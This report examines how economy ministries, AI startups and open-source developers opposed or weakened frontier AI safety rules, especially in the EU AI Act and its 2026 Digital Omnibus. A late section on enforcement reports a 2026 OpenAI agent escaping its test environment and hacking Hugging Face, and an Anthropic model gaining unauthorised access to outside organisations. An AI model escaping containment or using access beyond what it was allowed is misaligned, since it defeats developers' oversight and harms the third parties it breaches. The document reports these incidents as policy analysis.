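# Opposition to AI safety rules from commerce departments, startups and open-source developers

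## The three groups and the measures they oppose

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators in Europe, Asia and the United States have proposed safety rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The rules aim to prevent severe harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a large cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. The companies that build frontier models, including OpenAI and Google, have lobbied over these rules from the start. Three groups outside the leading companies have also repeatedly opposed or weakened them: government departments responsible for trade and industry, AI startups and their investors, and developers who publish models for anyone to download or who build on such models.

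The objections of commerce departments, startups and open-source developers depend on the details of the rules, because a measure that a large company can carry out by hiring a few people can be impossible for a volunteer project.

### The measures, from lightest to heaviest

Most proposals draw on the same stock of measures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine American, European and voluntary schemes. All nine ask developers to write a safety plan, assess risks, reduce them and publish the plan. The schemes differ more over the heavier measures. Roughly in order of the burden on a developer, the main ones are:

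1. A published safety framework. The developer writes down which severe risks it tests for, what result would count as too dangerous and what it would do then. Twelve companies' frameworks appear in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, who call the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain, partly because few outsiders have checked whether companies follow them.
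2. Incident reports. The developer tells the authorities when something goes badly wrong. California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law, typically allows 15 days, and 24 hours where someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to fifteen for lesser harms.
3. Testing before release. The developer or a government agency probes the model for dangerous abilities while there is still time to hold it back. As of mid-2026, five American developers gave the US government early access to models by agreement, without a law that obliged them to.
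4. Independent audits. An outside evaluator tests the model or checks the developer's compliance. Illinois requires this in its S.B. 315, while California only asks developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped write the EU's code, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework".
5. Liability. The developer pays for harm that its model causes, sometimes including harm by users. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, treats relief from this risk as valuable enough to trade. Under his proposal developers could accept oversight by private certifiers, which the government would authorise, and gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse.
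6. Licensing. The developer may not release a model, or may not even build it, without government approval. OpenAI itself argued for licensing powerful models in 2023. The American state laws that have since passed stop well short of it.

The ranking is rough. An audit costs money every time, whereas liability may cost nothing for years and then bankrupt a company.

In the United States, people also disagree over whether the federal government or the states may set the rules. Congress had passed no frontier-model law by mid-2026, so several states wrote their own. The Trump administration responded by seeking preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. It says it wants a light national law that displaces present and future state laws. Preemption need not weaken safety, since a strict federal law could also replace lax state ones.

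### Which models a rule covers

Legislators usually decide which models a law covers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The amount above which a legal duty applies is called a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act puts basic documentation and copyright duties on models from 10^23 FLOP and its heaviest duties on models from 10^25. S.B. 53 starts at 10^26, ten times the EU's upper threshold, and covers only developers with at least $500 million in revenue the year before. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher because developers often don't disclose training compute.

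Thresholds exist largely to exempt small developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, describes them as a compromise between what should be scrutinized and what officials can measure. Compute is measurable, and developers can estimate it before training begins, but it is only a proxy for danger.

Ball points out that the frontier moves, so a fixed compute threshold gradually comes to cover smaller firms that may lack the means to comply. A threshold can also miss capable models. Distillation, for example, trains one model on the outputs of another, which can give a small model much of a larger one's ability with far less compute. The EU's AI Office can address this by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

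The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants AI rules to exempt startups based on revenue. The firm's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues that many compute and cost thresholds fail to exempt startups, because a small team may build a costly model. S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a training cost threshold of $100 million. The point about small teams is fair, but a revenue test also exempts a well-funded company that has trained a dangerous model and sold nothing yet.

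### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. Companies such as Anthropic keep their models' weights private and let customers send requests over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, but the strict definition also requires the code, information about the training data and a licence that lets anyone use and change the model. Meta's Llama models usually do not qualify because their licences are restrictive and their training code is missing.

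A developer cannot undo the release of a model once people have downloaded copies. A hosting site can delete the model, which stops casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can keep running it or post it elsewhere. Unlike the owner of a closed model, the developer also cannot force a repair on those copies.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, accounts for much of the benefit and much of the danger of open-weight models. It lets a hospital adapt a free model to medical notes, or a small team adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. It also lets people remove safeguards, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that this has been done to thousands of open-weight text models. Developers have some defences, but they must use them early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that filtering harmful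 material out of the training data is ten times more effective at preventing malicious fine-tuning than adding protections afterwards.

The same experts estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. An open-weight model released in one country becomes available in every country, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of these models as a shared international concern.

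### What each group stands to lose

Commerce and industry departments are responsible for growth, exports and investment. They see a safety rule as a cost to the firms they are supposed to help, and perhaps as a reason for investors to build elsewhere. Trade statistics do not show the disasters a rule prevents, and if one happened, other ministries would deal with most of the consequences. These incentives vary, though. The US Commerce Department promotes American business but also houses CAISI, the government's AI testing centre.

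Governments often present this interest as national rivalry, arguing that rules slow their companies while foreign competitors press ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) rejects three assumptions behind this argument: that a technological lead lasts, that safety rules slow innovation, and that speed without rules makes a country safer. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a lead gained through deregulation soon vanishes. An official could draw the opposite lesson from the same figures, because a country only slightly ahead has little time to lose. Abiri also argues that good rules can help innovation, but much of the research on that question concerns environmental law.

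Startups object first to cost. Their investors and lobbyists call them Little Tech to distinguish their political interests from those of the technology giants. Reading a statute and writing a safety plan can take nearly as much work at a firm of ten people as at one of ten thousand. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) says that a 200 percent rise in fixed compliance costs turns a startup's operating margin from plus 13 percent to minus 7. The figure appears to come from Harvard Kennedy School Student Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization Maybe Holding Start-Ups Back*, which simulates a company's accounts and draws on its writers' experience with a self-driving startup. If nothing else in the accounts changes, tripling compliance costs takes 20 points off the margin only if compliance already took a tenth of revenue.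 That share may be plausible for a self-driving car company, but it is a strange starting point for a small software company.

Better evidence comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. In the studies that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews, technology firms' profits fell by 2.1 percent. Firms cut their data storage by 26 percent, yet production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Small firms bore the burden, while large ones gained from the resulting market concentration.

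*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, by Trebbi and Zhang, measures the share of a firm's wage bill spent on compliance work of any kind. The share peaks at firms of about 500 employees, where it is some 47 percent higher than at the smallest firms. According to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, the likely causes include tiered rules and uneven enforcement as well as fixed costs. In a Cato Institute brief of the same title, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic acknowledge that they did not separately measure the cost of setting up a compliance system, which is what startups would most like to know. Cost estimates for AI laws are weaker still. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* calls existing ones "notoriously unreliable" and instead tries asking chatbots to act as compliance officers.

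So the fixed-cost argument is sound against a rule that treats every developer alike, but much weaker against a law like S.B. 53 that exempts companies below a high revenue threshold. An exemption does not remove startups' second worry. Most of them are downstream developers, who build on models made by others, so they are harmed if a rule leads a large developer to withdraw a free model or raise its price, even when the rule doesn't apply to them. Where a law does cover downstream developers, some may leave the market, and *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) adds that they may lack the access they need to make a model safer. Startups also depend on investors and often hope to be bought, and investors and buyers will pay less for a company with an open-ended legal risk.

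Once open-source developers publish a model's weights, they cannot monitor how people use copies on other people's machines, block bad users or switch those copies off. Many safety measures depend on a developer being able to do these things. Ball concedes that usage monitoring is often infeasible for open developers and that they cannot guarantee some other safeguards at all. A duty that a closed developer meets by spending money may therefore amount to a ban on open release. Supporters of regulation conclude from the same lack of control that the checks must come before publication, since nobody can add them later.

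### Interests, arguments and regulatory capture

A person's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but the claim may still be true. For example, a startup founder who warns that a bill would ruin small firms gains if legislators believe the warning, and the bill may in fact ruin small firms.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to opponents by questioning their motives and by addressing their claims. It reports that a prominent article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy did not disclose the company ties of five of its seventeen authors, and it compares such calls to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and oil industries. These points about motive do not refute the article's claims. The paper also argues that developers hold much of the evidence about their own models, so waiting for evidence before requiring disclosure can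 mean waiting indefinitely. This second argument is a good reply to people who oppose transparency rules for lack of evidence, but it does less to justify licensing or heavy liability, which demand more than information.

Each side also accuses the other of regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. In the classic version, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, established firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep rivals out. Startups and open-source developers make this charge when a leading AI company endorses licensing. Capture can also occur when an industry blocks or guts a rule the public needs. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture tends to happen because a concentrated industry has more money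 than the diffuse public and more reason to spend it on legislation. Venture capital firms fit that description as well as large AI companies do.

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, rather than excessive ones. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss, came up in 15 of the interviews. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, and cite Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Sam Altman among their examples.

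Later studies give a mixed picture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) counted 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles about four policy events between 2023 and 2025, with "regulation stifles innovation" among the dominant narratives. The count depends on what journalists chose to report, and repeating a narrative does not prove that it changed a law. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments to US agencies and found little sign that businesses use comments alone to swamp officials with technical material. Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length. However, public comments may be the least important channel of influence, even though they are the most visible. Neither study provides much information about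 startups, since the first is about "Big AI" and the second puts businesses of every size in a single category.

Many opponents of these measures reject the label "opposed to AI safety". Some say they object to one measure but would accept another, or that a rule should wait until someone has shown a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" and also for government testing of frontier models. Ball argues against compute thresholds and in favour of a system of private oversight. In 2025 he judged that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed their added risks, but wrote that this could change with the next generation.

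## European economy ministries and the AI Act, 2023 to 2026

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. Its draft regulated AI systems according to their use, so software for law enforcement faced strict requirements and spam filters faced almost none. This scheme did not suit models with many uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament therefore voted to put duties on every foundation model, then the usual term for a large model that other companies adapt to many tasks. The final Act calls these general-purpose AI models.

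The Parliament needed the agreement of the Council, which represents the national governments. The two bodies negotiate with the Commission in meetings called trilogues. The Commission had suggested a two-tier compromise, with light duties for most foundation models and stricter ones for the most capable. Spain, which held the Council's presidency, supported it, but France, Germany and Italy did not. On 18 November 2023, 18 days before the trilogue that was supposed to settle the Act, they circulated a joint paper against putting rules for foundation models in the law at all, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

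### The French, German and Italian paper

Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) is a non-paper, the Brussels term for an informal, non-binding statement of position. It names no ministers, but its wording suggests that it came from the economy ministries. On 30 October three ministers had met in Rome: Adolfo Urso, Italy's minister of enterprises and "Made in Italy", Robert Habeck, Germany's minister for economic affairs and climate action, and Bruno Le Maire, France's minister of economy, finance and industrial and digital sovereignty. In their joint communiqué, reproduced in the Italian Embassy in Paris' *Italy, Germany and France agree on strengthening their cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, they described the meeting as part of a series on industrial cooperation and promised to reduce "unnecessary administrative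 burdens on Companies". The November paper repeats this phrase with the same capital "C".

The paper mainly argues that the Act should regulate the application of AI "and not the technology as such", because the risks lie in how people use AI systems. For foundation models, the three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and limits. It might give the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report a developer that broke the code.

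There would be no fines at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period of unspecified length and did not correct themselves, governments could then design sanctions after an impact assessment. The codes might have covered more than transparency, since the paper refers to principles agreed by the G7 countries, but it proposes no penalties, even later, for breaking other parts of the codes.

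The argument for regulating uses works well for many products. A bank that scores loan applicants with a model chooses that use, knows its customers and can answer to a regulator. The argument works badly for deliberate misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will not file a risk assessment, and the developer may be the only party who obeys the law. Some harms also happen before anyone uses the model. A report by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, with more than 50 signatories, gave the example of privacy violations in collecting training data, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. The non-paper is partly consistent with this view, since it includes an expectation that developers secure their models "against abuse". The remaining disagreement is whether the developer's duties should be binding.

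The French government had taken the opposite view in May 2022, when France held the Council's presidency. It proposed regulating these models regardless of how people used them, with requirements for their training data.

The three governments also opposed the two-tier approach, without giving a reason. Habeck had warned in October that very large companies could comply with an excessive AI Act while smaller ones such as Aleph Alpha, a German developer, might struggle. The opposition to two tiers is the oddest part of the paper, because they would have addressed much of that concern by placing the strict duties on the most capable models, most of them American. Perhaps the ministers were thinking of the European companies they hoped would catch up with OpenAI in a few years, which would then move into the upper tier too.

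### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

France and Germany each had one company that could plausibly catch up. Mistral started in Paris in April 2023 and had 22 employees. Just over two months later, its representatives met Roberto Viola, who headed the Commission's digital policy department, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The founder of Dust, another French AI startup, joined Mistral at a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron and marvelled afterwards that the state had announced something he had suggested a week earlier.

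Mistral's best-connected advocate was Cédric O, who advised the company and owned part of it. He had been Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022, and in office he had said "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules in Europe and America. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the Parliament's version of the Act would leave Europe behind the United States. Another organiser, Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, was a founding partner of a fund that had invested in Mistral. In October, O said the Act could "kill" Mistral.

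O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat on the committee that advised the French government on generative AI. France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues, and Corporate Europe Observatory cites reports that his Mistral shares earned him 23 million euros. His change of view could still be sincere, since ChatGPT changed many people's minds about AI between 2022 and 2023, in both directions. But he was advising the French government on the burden of the law while he had a large stake in a company it would affect.

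Aleph Alpha had similar access in Berlin. Between June and November 2023 it had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the cabinet's summer retreat. In lobbying papers that the German watchdog LobbyControl obtained, the company argued for regulating applications but not models. This became the government's position. Andrulis said the same in public: "Use cases yes, but foundational technology not at all."

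Baden-Württemberg's administration also used Aleph Alpha's technology, and the federal digital minister, Volker Wissing, wanted to adopt the same system "as quickly as possible". At the press conference where the company announced $500 million in funding, Habeck said that even the best regulation would be a small victory if Europe had no companies of its own. An internal memo at his ministry (BMWK) in April 2023 recommended "making the BMWK visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much press coverage.

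American companies were also lobbying for weaker rules and had started earlier. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, 78 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. The group nevertheless considers the two startups' lobbying decisive, because they could win over national governments. That is plausible, though the ministers had their own industrial reasons and may not have needed much persuading.

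### The compromise of December 2023

The paper led the Commission to weaken its two-tier proposal within a day. On 19 November, TIME reports, the Commission offered a version in which the most powerful models would face only an additional, non-binding code of conduct. The Parliament's negotiators also "left the door open" to a code.

Members of the European Parliament objected publicly. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wrote that the Parliament could not accept the three governments' proposal. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, had already called the Council's direction "an absolute no go".

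The researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus also expressed concern, and on 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government in a letter that an Act that left out foundation models would be "a historic failure". In a statement carried by ANSA (2023), Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, called innovation versus regulation "a false dichotomy" that technology companies had peddled for years. That goes too far, since some rules do slow some companies down, but the three governments had offered no estimate of what the Commission's upper tier would cost.

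The negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. Under the deal, every developer of a general-purpose model has basic documentation and copyright duties, with a partial exemption for open-source models. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the possibility of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have systemic risk unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, test the models (including with adversarial tests), report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

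The Parliament's biggest concession was on scope. It had wanted substantial duties on all foundation models, including checks on fundamental rights, but got them for very few. Corporate Europe Observatory counted only GPT-4 above the threshold at the time. By 8 May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking more than 30 such models, according to the technology vendor Tech Jacks Solutions, compared with about eighteen in CSIS's study. On either count, the number of models above the threshold grew without any change in the law.

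France, Germany and Italy had opposed two tiers, binding rules and early sanctions, but they accepted an Act with two tiers, binding rules and fines. It is also stricter than the Commission's offer of 19 November. The Act kept some of what their paper proposed. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Although the duties began in August 2025, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. That year without fines looks much like the observation period in their paper, except that it had an end date.

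### What became of the national champions

Both companies accepted the result. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis called it "fine". The Act still included the binding upper tier and duties for smaller models, though the companies' defenders can argue that lobbying had removed the dangerous parts. The prediction that the Act could kill Mistral was never tested, and it applied at most to the Parliament's version.

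In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft invested 15 million euros and would train and distribute Mistral's models on its servers. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that Mistral was negotiating the deal while it lobbied to soften the AI Act. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft, and the Commission said it would look at the partnership under competition rules.

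Mistral had asked for special consideration as Europe's independent alternative to the American giants, so its pending deal with Microsoft was relevant to that request, although distribution through an American cloud may have helped it grow. The timing of the deal does not show that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying. Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules, and 15 million euros was too small an investment to give Microsoft control of a company that investors already valued in the billions.

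Aleph Alpha is harder to reconcile with the ministers' theory. Fortune (2025) reported that by January 2025 well-funded startups in Germany and Britain had "sputtered or stopped making major models", leaving only Mistral. The Act's duties on models did not apply until that August, so compliance costs can hardly explain the decline, although worries about future rules might have put off some investors. A frontier developer needs enormous amounts of capital and computing power, which softening the AI Act did not provide.

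Mistral has survived and now sells independence from foreign AI. Its August 2026 announcement, *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, set out plans for up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030. In October Mensch warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI (Constantin 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). The concern is real, since a government that depends on foreign models can lose access to them or face new terms, and a European developer is some insurance against that. But this is an argument for public money, computing power and contracts, and it has little bearing on whether the developer should have to test its models for severe risks.

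Mensch has continued to criticize other companies' safety proposals. In 2023 he told TIME that regulating applications was the only way to prevent "US regulatory capture". In June 2026 he said that the regulation OpenAI and Anthropic wanted would stop competitors from catching up (franceinfo, *Solidifier des monopoles*, 2026). By September he was calling the American safety debate a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and saying that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026). If those rivals have been negligent, that is a reason to want enforceable rules for them.

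### The campaign for a pause

After the Act became law in August 2024, companies turned to its details and timetable, starting with the code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta called the code's second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published an open letter asking the Commission to pause two parts of the Act for two years: the duties on general-purpose models, due that August, and the rules for high-risk systems, due a year later. Startup founders and investors made a similar appeal at about the same time. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause and no grace period. The Commission published the finished code of practice that month, and Mistral signed it weeks after signing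 the letter. The model duties took effect on schedule.

The original 2021 draft was written to regulate high-risk systems, such as software that decides who gets a job or a loan. The companies had a stronger case on these systems. The Act relies on technical standards to specify what a manufacturer or a bank must do to comply, and the bodies responsible for writing them were late. Companies would have had to redesign their products before the requirements were finished.

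Some national governments also sought to delay the AI Act. In June 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause. In November, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, France and Germany jointly asked for a twelve-month delay to the high-risk rules only. Two years earlier, both governments had focused on opposing rules for foundation models. By 2025 the high-risk rules probably mattered more to them, because those rules cover carmakers, banks and hospitals across Europe, while the heaviest duties on models fall on a handful of developers, mostly American. The US government was also pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules.

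The Commission published its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws, on 19 November 2025. It proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems until standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that this did not directly affect the Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models.

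The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026 and reached a provisional deal with the Parliament on 7 May, and both had formally approved the text by the end of June, according to the law firm Heuking (2026). The final version replaced the conditional delay with fixed dates. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
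|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
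| Commission's power to investigate and fine those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The companies got most of the delay they had asked for on high-risk systems (16 of the 24 months for stand-alone systems), but none on frontier models. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

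### Enforcement of the frontier rules

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, access the models to evaluate them, order corrective measures and have models taken off the European market. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini 2026). All the duties on general-purpose models are now enforceable, including the systemic-risk duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

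The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the office's approach before that date as "very cooperative". The office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

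The AI Act's first hard case came from two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent the companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

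The Hugging Face incident poses a problem for the ministers' 2023 argument. The agent escaped while still in testing, so there was no hospital, bank or other user whose application a regulator could have controlled. Only the developer could have prevented the escape. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such a case.

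In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use the full range of penalties. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify those declarations. By early December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open before the end of the month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

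## How open-source developers won an exemption in the EU AI Act

France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for any foundation model. Open-source developers complained more narrowly that legislators had written the rules for companies with a product, a legal department and their own computers.

The Commission's 2021 draft placed little burden on open-source developers, because it did not cover models until someone built them into a high-risk system. In December 2022 the Council proposed applying many of the high-risk requirements to "general purpose AI systems", including open-source ones. The Parliament's version of June 2023 exempted open-source components that nobody supplied commercially, and it did not count sharing them on a public repository as putting them on the market, but the exemption appeared not to cover foundation models.

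### The coalition paper of July 2023

Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future responded in July 2023 with *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. EleutherAI and LAION are non-profit research groups that publish models and datasets. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and Hugging Face are companies whose websites depend on people sharing code and models, so the coalition represented businesses as well as volunteers.

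The coalition's main objection was that the Act might treat "upstream open source projects as if they are commercial products", as GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* put it. Upstream projects make the components that other people build into products. Ordinarily, a volunteer shares open-source code under a licence that disclaims liability, and a manufacturer that uses the code is responsible for the finished product. The EU was then writing similar protections into its cybersecurity and product liability laws, and the coalition wanted the same for AI.

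The coalition also went through the Parliament's duties and explained why a volunteer project could not carry them out:

- A quality management system needs a finished product to measure against, and staff who know the law.
- A requirement to involve independent experts could mean paying an auditor.
- Volunteers often train models on borrowed computers, and only the owner of the computers can measure the energy used.
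- Developers had to keep documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI had existed for nearly three years before it became a legal entity that could keep anything.

These are good objections, except perhaps the one about auditors. The coalition argued that open models already receive independent scrutiny. For example, a reporter investigating why the photo app Lensa produced sexualised images of women found the likely cause in LAION's public dataset. But this scrutiny happened after release. That may be early enough to correct a bias in the next version, but it is too late if the model is dangerous.

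The coalition asked for a clear definition of "AI component", a guarantee that developing components together and publishing them would not trigger the Act, an AI Office that worked with open-source developers, and permission to test research models with the public, for instance through online demonstrations. It also asked for two tiers of duties on foundation models. All foundation models, including the coalition's own, would need risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and transparency. Heavier duties would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or above a threshold set by the AI Office.

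### What the final Act exempts

The December 2023 compromise had two tiers, much as the coalition had proposed. The legislators then exempted open-source models from documentation duties, even though the coalition had offered to accept them. The table shows the result. A "provider" is the person or company legally responsible for a model, usually the developer that first makes it available in the EU.

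| Duty on the provider | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Required |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Required | Required |
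| A public summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Risk assessment and reduction, model evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity | Does not apply | Required |

To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and information on how to use it under a free and open-source licence. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 did not change these terms in Article 53, which contains the main duties.

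The legislators gave their reasons in Recital 104. An open release makes much of the relevant information public, so they saw less need for paperwork. But the release does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or whether they respected copyright, so the last two general duties remain. The copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining.

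The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk because it is based on transparency, and knowing a model's architecture does not stop anyone from using it in a cyberattack. Whether open weights make such attacks more likely is disputed, and the US Commerce Department took up that question in 2024. When a developer distils a large model into a smaller one, the Commission does not count the large model's compute toward the smaller model's total. A distilled open model can therefore stay exempt even if the original was far above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, unless the Commission designates the distilled model as a systemic risk.

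The coalition did less well on public repositories. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list uploading a model to a repository for download as an example of placing it on the market. The provider is the uploader rather than the site that hosts the file, which suits Hugging Face. For a joint project, the provider is usually whoever coordinates it. Volunteers' one remaining defence is that the Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", though this can include models supplied free of charge. The Commission intends to judge such questions case by case.

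### The dispute over what counts as open

Open Future, a member of the coalition, criticised the exemption within a week of the deal. Its *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) welcomed the two tiers but objected that open models could now be less transparent than closed ones. It argued that well-run open-source projects document their work anyway, so the exemption would mainly attract companies that wanted to avoid basic disclosure. Open Future proposed limiting the exemption to AI systems. The Act separately exempts open-source systems unless they are banned, high-risk or subject to transparency duties, as chatbots are.

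Critics call it open-washing when a company describes a restricted release as open source. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) proposed judging models on 14 dimensions, including training data, documentation and licence, because a model can be open in some ways and closed in others.

In April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament complained to the Commission about open-washing, the practice of mislabelling AI models as open source. Their letter, which the Open Source Initiative hosts as *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), names Meta's Llama models. Meta barred people from using Llama to train other AI systems and made highly successful businesses negotiate a special licence. The signatories included Axel Voss and Brando Benifei, who had both defended binding rules for foundation models. The signatories also objected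 that companies were withholding code and information about training data, which left small firms unable to assess the legal risks of the models they built on. Small firms can lose out from the exemption because it excuses open-source developers from a duty meant to inform companies like them.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 mostly gave the members what they wanted on licences. To qualify, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. These rules should disqualify Llama, which requires successful businesses to get a special licence. Developers may still ask for credit and require that modified versions carry the same licence.

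The guidelines also let developers restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) lists this among the changes from the consultation draft. The provision is hard to reconcile with another paragraph of the guidelines, which permits no restrictions on use beyond credit and sharing terms. But without it, developers would lose the exemption for prohibiting dangerous uses, while less careful developers would keep it.

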